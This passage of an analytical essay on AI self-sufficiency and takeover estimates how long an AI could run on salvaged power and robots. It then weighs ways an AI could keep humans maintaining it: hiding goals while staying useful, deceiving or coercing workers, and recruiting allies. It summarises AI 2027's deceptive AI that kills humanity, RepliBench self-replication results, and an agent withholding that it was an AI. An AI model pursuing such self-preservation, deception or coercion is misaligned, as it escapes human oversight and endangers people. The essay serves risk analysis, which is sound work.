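| 1,000 tasks with a 99.9% chance each | 37% |
| The chance for each task is only 99% | 0.004% |
| There are 10,000 tasks | 0.005% |
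| Engineers get three more attempts at each unsolved task, with a 50% chance each time | 88% |
| Every task has a substitute with a 90% chance of working | 90% |
| A simpler design needs only 300 tasks | 74% |
| A simpler design needs 300 tasks, and each has such a substitute | 97% |

The original calculation assumes engineers get one try at each task, when in reality they would keep trying. It also assumes there is only one way to make each thing, but the Chinese company SMIC reportedly made 7-nanometre chips, which are fairly advanced, with an older type of lithography scanner instead of ASML's EUV machines. The older scanners are also complicated, but two companies make them, while only ASML makes EUV machines.

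Simpler designs could shorten the list itself. Lin describes lithography machines that draw a circuit directly on the wafer without a mask. They are too slow for mass production, but manufacturers use them for prototypes and small batches. An AI that needed a few thousand chips a year, and could use older, slower ones, might not need the mask-making industry at all. NASA's team did something similar when it designed its factory around 18 elements instead of 84. But if a simpler chip did a hundredth of the work, an AI would need 100 times as many, and the power to run them, to think at the same speed.

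An AI also needs time to retry. While people keep production going, it can fail at a task for years without much harm. If people were gone, it would have to succeed before the existing equipment wore out, and salvage could only delay that deadline.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong too, and Cotra and Lee disagree about what should replace it. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95–99% of a job and companies to hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot for it. If so, cost determines which tasks are left over, and there will be far more than one in 1,000. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the leftover tasks together, much as language models learnt coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. A good enough robot could then take over hundreds of tasks at once, but if its hands couldn't do fine work, all the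 tasks that required it would stay undone.

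## How long could AI systems last if the people were gone?

Suppose everyone on Earth died at the same moment and every machine stayed intact. An AI that planned ahead would try to avoid this, since it would lose its repair crews. But the thought experiment is useful because it sets aside strategy, politics and human resistance, and isolates the physical question of whether the machines could keep themselves running with what people had left behind.

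### The first day without grid operators

A power grid stores very little electricity, so its power stations have to match demand from second to second. If demand exceeds supply by too much, the generators slow down and safety equipment disconnects them, which puts more load on the rest. Operators can stop the shutdowns from spreading by cutting off customers. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) explains that they had to do this in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm pushed up demand and caused problems at power stations that weren't protected against freezing.

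One of the few estimates for a grid with nobody at the controls answers a reader's question about zombies. It appeared in about 2004 on The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer site, and its author had spent many months in power-station control rooms. Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, goes through the main types of power station in North America:

| Type of station | How long it might run unattended | What would stop it |
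|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours in many cases | Unanswered alarms, or no more coal reaching the burners |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A problem that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | An equipment failure |

The grid would probably fail before many of these power stations did. Una guesses that blackouts would begin within 4–6 hours, and that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. After a week, only a few abandoned sites would still be producing power.

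The blackout of August 2003 suggests that a power grid could fail within hours if nobody were running it. More than 265 power stations shut down within a few hours, even though operators were trying to contain the failure. The operators kept an isolated "island" of nearly 6,000 megawatts running in western New York and later used it to restart the grid. That island wouldn't have formed if nobody had been at work.

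These are an experienced person's guesses, and some are out of date. Coal supplied about half of American electricity when they were made and supplies far less now. At least one detail also looks wrong. Una mentions Canada's Pickering 7 as a reactor that went more than 700 days between refuellings, but reactors of that type are refuelled while they run and would stop within about a week without fresh fuel. Still, correcting for these problems is unlikely to raise the estimate from a day to several months.

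### What an AI at the controls could change

Una's estimate assumes that nobody answers the alarms. An AI with access to the control systems could answer them. It could also cut off whole cities, since nobody would be living there.

A slower scenario in the same column is a better guide to this case. Operators who saw the disaster coming would split the grid into islands, disconnect areas they no longer needed to supply, and disable alarms that might shut a station down unnecessarily. Fuel would then set the limit. Nuclear stations could run for perhaps a year or more, and hydroelectric ones until some essential part wore out. Coal stations have about 45–60 days of coal on site, which could last six months or more at lower power.

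The coal figure depends on people, though, because somebody has to bulldoze the coal onto a conveyor. Without a driver or a robot, the station would have only the coal already in its bunkers, which lasts about a day at most at full output. An AI with no robots would do much better with a data centre next to a hydroelectric dam, which might supply electricity for weeks or months before a bearing failed or debris blocked the water intake.

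During the COVID-19 pandemic, utilities found out how few people they could manage with. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) describes a power station in Utah that stored food and prepared to run with a skeleton crew for an extended period. Elsewhere, some workers lived on site, and Southern California Edison postponed maintenance that wasn't critical. But even a skeleton crew can replace a fuse, and someone eventually has to do the postponed maintenance. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic*, grid operators worried that if too many workers fell ill, power stations, substations and lines could become damaged or unusable.

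*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) recommends housing vital workers on site, but it also recommends that countries plan how to meet basic needs if the infrastructure collapses anyway.

Very little evidence exists about longer periods. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) briefly reviews power stations and suggests that most need key equipment replaced regularly. The review found little precedent for keeping a power source running without modern supply chains, but the paper describes the review as very shallow. Any claim about whether an AI could run an ordinary power station for ten years is therefore guesswork.

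Backup generators would add a little time. Suppose a data centre stores enough diesel for two days at full load. If the AI shut down nine-tenths of the servers, and most of the generators with them, the fuel might last two to three weeks. The AI would have to connect another source of electricity before then, which it couldn't do without some kind of body.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

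Two commenters argued about this under Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay about scenarios in which an AI that needs very little computing power suddenly becomes superintelligent. One doubted that such an AI could do without human industry. That commenter expected grids to fail within days of civilisation's collapse, the AI to run out of power in two weeks at most, and robots and solar-powered chips to stop working within weeks or months. The evidence was two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies, but the estimate for the grid is close to Una's.

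The other person replied with a much smaller scenario. Everyone has suddenly died, but one AI, about as clever as John von Neumann, is running on a single chip connected to a solar panel. The AI remotely controls two robots that search for more equipment. Each chip and panel they bring back lets another copy of the AI run, and they build more robots from scavenged parts. The person asked what would break within weeks.

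Solar cells can work for 30 years, and chips may last for decades if the AI keeps them clean and cool. If one robot breaks down, another can repair it. The robots' hands needn't be very good, because even remote-controlled robots that students built for about $20,000 can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

The sceptic then conceded the point, saying they had missed that the AI was off the grid. They agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. So the two had disagreed mostly because they assumed different power supplies, and the short deadlines in the debate apply to an AI that depends on the grid.

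The concession was generous, because the scenario leaves out some practical problems. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, so the robots would have to rewire them. They would also need more than one panel per chip to keep it running all the time. A rooftop panel might average 60 watts over the year, counting nights and clouds, while a data-centre chip with its cooling might need 1,000 watts. One panel and a battery could run the chip for about an hour and a half a day, so running it continuously would take about 17 panels. A 60-kilowatt-hour electric car battery could keep four such chips going through a 14-hour night.

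A competent electrician could solve all of these problems with parts from an ordinary town. It is less clear whether two cheap robots could, since making coffee in a tidy kitchen is much easier than taking panels off a roof.

Another commenter in a similar discussion argued that if a clumsy robot built a second robot from car parts, the second would probably be clumsier, and the work would wear out the first. If each generation were only 80% as precise as the one before, about a third of the original precision would remain after five generations. This would be a serious problem if robots built everything by hand, but a good lathe can cut a part far more precisely than its operator could by hand. The world would be full of abandoned lathes, though the AI would have to get them working and keep them accurate.

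### How far would salvage go?

In a separate forum argument, one participant made more generous assumptions. They imagined being uploaded to any computer in the world after everyone had died, with control of any 10,000 robots, and thought it would still be hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new chips. They suggested that to manage without people, an AI would need at least a data centre, a power station, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level abilities before it attacked.

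The other side asked why 10,000 robots would all break beyond repair. They argued that the AI would be left with all the world's equipment, including millions of new chips still packaged in warehouses. If chips in storage have a half-life of several decades, the AI might not need to make new ones for a century.

Heninger estimates that GPUs last only five to seven years, but a chip that runs hot all day will probably fail sooner than one in storage. How long a stock of spares lasts depends on how many chips the AI has to keep running. Suppose it has a million spares, half of which go bad every 30 years in storage, and that 20% of the chips in use fail each year. An AI that needed 1,000 chips could keep replacing them for about 200 years, and most of the spares would go bad in storage before they were needed. An AI that needed a million chips would run out of spares in less than five years.

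Chips are therefore unlikely to be the limiting factor for a small AI. Batteries may be a bigger problem, because they deteriorate even when unused. Without good batteries, robots could still work while plugged into a power cable, but they would have trouble collecting parts from the next city.

### How quickly a robot fleet shrinks

Robots have moving parts, so they wear out faster than chips. In his debate with Cotra, Lee described a prototype humanoid robot that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days of use. He also imagined one that had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow kept grinding down. As Cotra and Lee discuss, companies wouldn't find such a robot worth buying, but an AI with no alternative might use it anyway.

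If the AI can't build any more robots, its fleet shrinks in the same way as a stock of chips that nobody replaces. The share left after t years is e^(-dt), where d is the failure rate, counting only robots that stop working for good. Suppose the AI starts with 10,000 robots and d is 0.5 a year without repairs. If the robots can repair each other well enough to halve d, the fleet lasts twice as long:

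| Years | Robots left without repair (d = 0.5) | Robots left with repair (d = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,100 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 820 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 67 | 820 |
| 20 | Probably none | 67 |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has left a large fleet of humanoid robots to maintain itself. They may be optimistic for robots like the ones Lee has in mind. A robot that broke down every week would need 52 repairs a year, and about 99% of them would have to succeed to keep d at 0.5.

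The repairs would also use up spare parts. If each repair took a new motor, 10,000 robots would need 520,000 motors a year, and a stock of five million suitable motors would last less than ten years. The AI could then adapt motors from cars and washing machines, though each substitute would take design work and might wear out sooner.

Repair only slows the decline, so to survive indefinitely the fleet has to build new robots. If each working robot builds an average of b new ones a year, the size of the fleet after t years is its starting size multiplied by

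e^((b - d)t)

So the fleet survives only if b is greater than d. With d at 0.25, every four robots would have to build more than one robot a year between them. Over five years, a fleet of 10,000 would grow to about 12,800 if b were 0.3, or shrink to about 7,800 if b were 0.2.

Building robots is much easier during salvage, because the AI only has to assemble existing parts. Once a part runs out, robots have to make it. A fleet that comfortably met the condition for 20 years could then start to shrink because it had no way to make good magnets. Computer chips would eventually run out too, and they are far harder to make than magnets.

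### Turchin's robot economy

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, thinks an AI would build its robot workforce before it killed anyone. In his essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI secretly takes over one country through human puppets. Before attacking the rest of the world, it has robots build more robots, including humanoid ones to operate machines designed for people.

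Turchin thinks an AI would need much more than two robots and a solar panel. It would need an economy about as large as the whole world's, with secret data centres that could survive a counter-attack. Much of this would be underground, so it couldn't use solar power. He sets these requirements mostly because his AI has to prepare for a war. An AI that was alone on Earth wouldn't have to hide or defend its solar panels, so his account doesn't show that the smaller setup would fail.

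He also suggests that building all this might take around a year, and calls chip plants the main difficulty. He gives no calculation, and an AI would probably need much longer, even with the world's existing factories to help. If the AI began with 10,000 robots and needed 100 million, the fleet would have to double about 13 times to finish in a year, or once every four weeks. In the survival condition, b would have to exceed d by more than nine, so each robot would have to build more than nine others a year while also digging mines and setting up chip plants.

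### Which assumptions decide the answer?

Depending on what the AI starts with, it could last for a few days or for as long as it liked. These are rough estimates for five cases:

| The AI's situation | What would probably fail first | Rough survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the grid, with no robots | The grid, then the diesel supply | Days to a few weeks |
| Controls a dam, with no robots | A part at the dam or in the data centre | Weeks to months |
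| Runs on solar power, with a few chips and 10,000 robots that can't build more | The robots | 10 to 40 years |
| The same, but the robots can also build others from salvage | Batteries, or another part that ages in storage | Decades |
| The same, but the robots can make every part | Nothing predictable | Indefinitely |

Off-grid power helps most at the start, because it removes the deadline the AI would otherwise face in the first few weeks. The AI could use that time to write better control software for its robots, which may be clumsy mainly because their current software is poor.

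The number of robots matters most when it is small. If each of two robots has a failure rate of 0.5 a year and neither repairs the other, the chance that both fail within a year is about 15%. With ten such robots, the chance that all fail within a year is less than one in 10,000, unless they share a fault.

However, the AI could use only some of the world's robots. Most would be scattered among factories and warehouses in different countries, and the internet and mobile networks would fail soon after the grid, so an AI in Texas couldn't control a robot in Shenzhen. Unless there were copies of the AI near the robots, it might control only a handful of machines in a fleet of 10,000, those within radio range, while thousands of others sat idle with flat batteries.

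Skill can partly make up for a lack of robots. A very capable AI would waste fewer parts, find substitutes sooner, and know which jobs to do first, such as storing batteries somewhere cool. But it would still have to learn some things by trying them, and an AI with two robots could lose both after a few accidents. The scenario with one solar panel assumes an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but even an AI that clever might lack practical experience of repairing solar equipment remotely.

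How much equipment the AI would have to keep running depends on how much computing power it needs. At 1,000 watts a chip, an AI that ran on eight chips would need about 130 solar panels, which the robots could find on a few streets of houses. One that needed a million chips would use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would have to maintain a huge power and cooling system. The sceptic in the first debate expected the first versions of any powerful AI to be inefficient, while the other side expected superintelligent AI to need far less computing power than today's systems seem to suggest. If the sceptic is right about that, the first AI that could attack humanity might need too many chips to run on salvaged equipment, even if a later one could run on a few.

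## How could an AI get people to maintain it?

An AI that needed more chips than it could salvage would have to keep people working for it. Companies already pay for the technicians, power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on. If an AI began pursuing goals that its owners hadn't chosen, it would need some way to keep that support going.

Holden Karnofsky's argument that AIs without bodies could still be dangerous depends on people doing physical work for them. He imagines AIs with roughly human abilities arriving in about 2036, and estimates that the computing power needed to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and recruit people through honest promises, deception or threats. But he expects people to do most of the work of spreading AI through the economy without being recruited, because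 it will make them money.

Several hundred million copies could earn a lot, but they would also need a huge stock of chips. Karnofsky's AIs would therefore depend on far more electricians and chipmakers than an AI running on a single chip. They could get that work done in at least five ways, and could combine them:

| Route | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staying useful | Owners who gain more from the AI than it costs to run | The owners switch to a better or cheaper model |
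| Earning money and buying services | An income, and somebody who can sign contracts | The business loses money, or a supplier closes the account |
| Persuading or deceiving workers | Repeated contact with the right people | Workers change their minds or learn the truth |
| Coercing workers | A believable threat and a way to check the work | Workers damage equipment, run away or get help |
| Allying with a company, state or faction | Something the ally wants | The ally loses power or turns against the AI |

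### Staying useful

An AI can get people to maintain it by being useful, even if it plans nothing. Suppose a model brings in $10 million a month and costs $6 million to run. Its owner will fix whatever breaks as long as the model keeps doing its job, even if it has hidden goals.

However, a model's usefulness protects the servers it runs on better than it protects the model itself. When a better model comes out, the owner can load it onto the same machines and keep the same technicians. If the old model cared about its own survival, maintenance of those machines would no longer help it.

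The AI would also have to keep doing what its owner wanted, at least as far as the owner could tell. This would work for an AI that only needs time, because its owner might meanwhile pay for robots that can do the repairs. The AI would then no longer need technicians, without having done anything to replace them.

### Earning money and buying services

The simplest way for an AI to buy maintenance would be to rent computers. The hourly price of a chip in a cloud company's data centre covers the electricity, the cooling and the wages of the person who replaces broken parts. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, renting eight chips continuously would cost about $210,000 a year. The AI wouldn't have to find a technician or know that a pump had failed. It would also pay only a small share of the cost of running the mines that supply the copper, because those mines have thousands of other customers.

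The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the skills this would take. Its RepliBench benchmark covers the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, including buying computing power and passing the identity checks for financial services. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

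AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The tests simplify the real tasks, and an AI would have to complete several of those tasks in a row. The models did best at the early stages, where they had to obtain money and computing power, but they struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep access to them.

Keeping access matters most for maintenance because rent is due every month. An AI with a 99% chance of keeping its account open each month would have only about a 30% chance of keeping it open for ten years.

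Some of the scores also come from a generous standard. In one round of tests, AISI gave seven models ten attempts at each task. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A model that fails 93% of the time can meet that standard if its attempts are independent. Ten attempts may be realistic for opening an account, but an AI that repeatedly failed to pay for its computers would lose them.

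The models in these tests are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute had no evidence at the time that models were trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Its tests measured what models could do if they tried, and none involved keeping a computer running for years.

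AI-run businesses are better evidence of whether an AI could earn enough to pay for its own upkeep. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling them metal cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and far fewer weeks ended in a loss.

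People still did a lot of the work. They delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to ask a person before it bought anything. Employees also had to stop it from making bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance until somebody pointed out that such contracts are illegal in the United States. Anthropic had given Claudius an AI manager to make it more disciplined, but the manager used the same underlying model and also supported the contract.

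After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, has since let AI agents hire people. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Luna offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that another Andon Labs agent hired a barista for a café in much the same way.

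Luna was better at finding workers than at managing them. It wrote an attendance policy and then forgot about it, and one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed everyone to ask if somebody could come in. On another day, Luna was offline when two customers tried to buy mugs, and the employee in the shop couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it.

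Luna's shop hadn't made a profit by the time of that report, but its workers were still paid because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their wages. The trials are therefore good evidence that an AI can recruit people for physical work in a large city, but not that it can earn enough to pay them. Luna also had a company to sign its lease and employment contracts. An AI without one would need somebody else to sign for it, so it might soon have to look for allies in order to earn money.

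An AI might earn much more by selling software or research, which it could deliver without any staff, than by running a small shop. But even a rich AI would need suppliers that were willing and able to sell to it, and in a war or an economic collapse there might be none.

### How many people would an AI need?

The number of people behind an AI's supply chain matters a great deal if the AI has to recruit or control them itself, but hardly at all as long as it can pay ordinary bills, because the economy already organises their work.

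Cotra guesses that an AI would need tens of millions of people to maintain it. In her debate with Lee, she says she wants to track how far that number falls as automation spreads. If an AI needed a million people, a takeover would require the cooperation of a large part of society. Cotra thinks that once it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

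She imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, while about a thousand people do the remaining odd jobs. Their work is directed human labour, with the AI guiding each worker through a camera and an earpiece. If a cooling pump stopped, the AI would send the nearest worker, look at the pump through the camera, and say which valve to close and which bolts to undo. It could correct the worker's mistakes as they happened.

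A worker taking instructions from an AI through an earpiece could repair a pump in the morning and a network cable in the afternoon. Those jobs usually go to people from different trades today, so directing workers this way could reduce the number an AI needed, even if robots didn't improve. The AI would need enough computing power to watch every worker at once. The several hundred million copies Karnofsky describes would be more than enough to assign one to each of tens of millions of workers.

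Lee agrees with much of this. He thinks an AI could run a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't.

But Lee doesn't believe a few thousand people would be enough, because jobs such as mining and cable repair are so scattered that an AI couldn't gather all its workers in one town. He doesn't know whether it would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people. He also points out that if an AI needed only a thousand workers, it could use robots for all of them, even if it had to keep repairing or replacing robots that broke down every week.

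The disagreement depends on how long faults can wait for a person, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an AI's supply chain has 20,000 sites that robots can't run without help, and each needs one person on hand day and night. A week has 168 hours, so filling each post would take about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, and the AI would need 100,000 people in total. But if most faults could wait a day, a travelling team of five might look after ten sites, and the total would fall to 10,000.

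The figure of 20,000 sites is invented, and nobody has counted the real ones, but the calculation suggests that the number of people needed depends on how long a fault can wait as well as on how good the robots are. A data centre with a spare pump can keep running until the repair team arrives, but a furnace that cracks if it cools down has to be fixed quickly. Lee's argument is strongest for urgent jobs. An AI could weaken it by building in more spare equipment, but it would then need more of everything.

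### Persuading workers

An AI wouldn't need to persuade most people in its supply chain, since they would be doing their normal jobs. Persuasion would matter if they had a reason to stop, such as a request from their government.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI can be. It covers four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems changed people's views more than any group of human persuaders did. They shifted ratings 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and spent hours preparing.

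The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to do something. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more than people who had chatted about an unrelated subject. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7p.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI conversations also had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. So one conversation probably wouldn't keep a reluctant technician at work for a year. An AI could talk to the technician on every shift, but Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

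The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI speaking through an earpiece could deliver words faster than the debaters typed, but it couldn't deliver 294 of them almost instantly, so it would probably lose some of its advantage.

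The participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. An AI might therefore be able to mislead workers about things they couldn't check, such as why a company needed a new power line. It would have more trouble misleading a mechanic about a pump the mechanic was looking at.

In a mild case of deception outside the laboratory, Luna sometimes told job applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, because it thought that volunteering this would confuse them and put off good candidates.

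The experiments involved paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text and had at most £1 to lose. Asking somebody to work nights for months, against the wishes of their family or government, is a much larger request. But an AI that could also offer good wages wouldn't have to rely on its arguments.

### Coercing workers

There is much less evidence about coercion, because experiments on it would be unethical. An AI would have to make threats that workers believed, and it would need robots, weapons or people to carry out most of them. Human enforcers would need their own reason to cooperate, so an AI would usually have to pay or persuade somebody before it could coerce a workforce.

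An AI would also have to tell whether a fault came from bad work or from chance. If a frightened mechanic left a fitting loose, it might leak weeks later, and the AI might never find out why. Cameras would help, because the AI could watch each step of a repair. Directing the workers would also make them easier to replace, whereas a chip engineer with 20 years of tacit knowledge could do a lot of damage by withholding it.

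Coercion also gets harder as the workforce grows. Suppose one worker in 1,000 did serious damage each year. An AI with 1,000 workers would face about one such incident a year, while an AI with 30 million would face about 30,000, spread over several continents. Cotra's number is therefore especially important for coercion, because paying tens of millions of people would be far easier than coercing them.

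### Finding an ally

A company or government could give an AI legal status, a workforce and perhaps an army all at once. A company might do this because the AI made it rich, a government to keep a military advantage, and a political faction to win power at home. They could do so without wanting an AI takeover, if they thought that they were using the AI and would be worse off without it.

Karnofsky suggests that AIs could promise to treat their allies well once they were in charge, and might mean it. An ally would have good reason to doubt the promise, because once the AI had enough robots, it would no longer need the ally's workers, and nobody could force it to keep its word. A careful ally would hold on to something the AI couldn't replace. The alliance might then be quite stable, but the AI wouldn't have full control.

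A single country probably couldn't supply everything either. It could provide electricity and repair crews, but the machines for making the most advanced chips come from several countries, which could stop selling them. The country could still keep its existing chips running for years, and might be able to make older kinds.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional account of a race between American and Chinese AI developers, shows how several of these routes could work together. In one of its two endings, an American AI called Agent-5 has goals that its developer doesn't know about. Agent-5 thinks it could probably seize power by force, but that people might still switch it off. So it gains influence by giving excellent advice and trading favours instead.

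By 2028 the American and Chinese militaries each fear the other's weapons, partly because their AIs have misled them. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and most regulations don't apply. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 gives them detailed instructions for building each factory through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

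The zones don't have to be self-sufficient in the meantime. *AI 2027* estimates that the robot economy would double in about a year by itself, and faster if it could trade with everyone else. Trade helps most at the start, when the factories depend on shipments from outside. Millions of people who never enter a zone therefore help maintain the AI by selling it things.

Hardly anyone in the story knowingly works for an AI takeover. According to a summary of AI 2027, the AI easily persuades people to deploy it more widely because they already wanted to. Karnofsky similarly expects people to spread AI through the economy for profit. The AI gets most of the labour it needs by staying useful, and it needs deception mainly to stop people asking what the factories are for.

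*AI 2027* is a story, so it can't show how likely any of this is. It assumes that Agent-5 becomes far more intelligent than any human, that investors put in trillions of dollars, and that the robots are good enough to take over from the workers who built the factories. Lee would probably object most to the assumption about robots, which would have to handle the scattered jobs as well as the factory work. The story also assumes that people keep trusting the AI through two years of enormous upheaval, though a serious accident in one of the zones might have ended that trust.

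The number of robots is roughly consistent with the rest of the story. If output started at a million a month and doubled every year, the zones would produce 30 million robots in about a year and a half. That would be enough to replace a workforce of the size Cotra has in mind, if each robot could do one person's job.

In *AI 2027*, people realise by late 2029 that they are obsolete. A few still earn money from the robot economy, for example by selling old equipment for scrap, but most live on a generous state income. In mid-2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5, which no longer needs anyone to repair its machines, decides that people are in its way and kills nearly all of them.

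## When could AI stop needing human maintenance?

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the AI no longer needs human repair crews by mid-2030. Ajeya Cotra's and Timothy B. Lee's estimates of when AI systems could become self-sufficient are at least 40 years apart.

### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She said in Planned Obsolescence that the AI systems could probably carry on for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

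Cotra's estimate of a 50% chance of self-sufficiency within ten years works out to about 7% a year, and Lee's estimate of a 10% chance within 20 years to about 0.5% a year. Cotra's near-term yearly estimate is therefore more than ten times Lee's. Lee's numbers imply a higher rate later, about 2% a year between the 20th year and the 50th.

Cotra bases her forecast on the expectation that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent in general. Lee doesn't strongly dispute the point about intelligence, and has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He worries about tacit knowledge, but he expects a long wait mainly because he thinks there won't be enough good robots.

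### Brains or bodies?

Companies already make humanoid robots by the tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that their control software limits them more than their bodies do, as she thinks was the case with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful very quickly. If the bodies are the problem, engineers will have to design and build better ones.

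One way to test whether a robot's hardware is good enough for a job is to have a person control it. If the person can do the job through the robot's arms, only the software is missing. Binder (2026) uses evidence of this kind in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* to argue that hardware isn't the bottleneck. Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

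This is decent evidence that simple hands can do skilled work, but it covers only the jobs that somebody thought worth doing that way. Remote control is also clumsier on today's humanoids than in these examples. The robotics engineer Benjie Holson guesses from videos that they are accurate to within 1–3 cm, with almost no force feedback. That is enough to fold a towel but not to plug a cable into a server.

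### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, thinks the missing feedback is a fundamental problem. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he writes that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she kept fumbling the matches and took four times as long.

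Tesla and Figure, two American companies that make humanoids, plan to train their robots on videos of people working. Brooks argues that the videos leave out most of what matters, including touch. Learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language models, but in each case engineers already had a good way to record the signal and knew which parts of it to keep. The telephone industry, for example, had worked out how much of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

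Readers raised good objections to the essay. One reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that people need touch to pick the right object out of a bag without looking. Another suggested that robots could use infrared, ultrasound or other sensors instead. Brooks said he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras, which is a much narrower claim than his title makes.

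The match experiment also gives some support to the other side, because the woman did light the match in the end, and an AI with nobody else to do the work could put up with slow robots. (She still had feeling in the rest of her hand, though, and had presumably lit a match before.)

Brooks also says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most factory robots use suction cups or a pair of parallel jaws. Manufacturers are more optimistic. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has produced over 15,000 dexterous hands, and that its newest model can sense touch over its whole surface. But that total doesn't show how long the hands last in factory use.

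Engineers could also adapt the work to suit robots' hands. Lee suggests giving machines bigger knobs, and Binder suggests mounting tools directly on a robot's arm. Brooks himself expects plenty of robots in 15 years, many with wheels and simple grippers, which people will still call humanoids. This weakens his essay as an objection to Cotra's forecast, since a self-sufficient AI wouldn't need robots that look or move like people. But somebody would have to refit the world's mines and power stations for whatever robots it had, and that could take decades.

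Brooks also warns that full-sized walking robots are dangerous to stand near, because they put a lot of energy into staying upright and can hit someone hard if they fall. A robot twice as tall needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three metres away. That danger wouldn't affect an AI that had outlived humanity, but it could slow sales now, and the AI would have only the robots that people had already bought.

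### What humanoid robots do now

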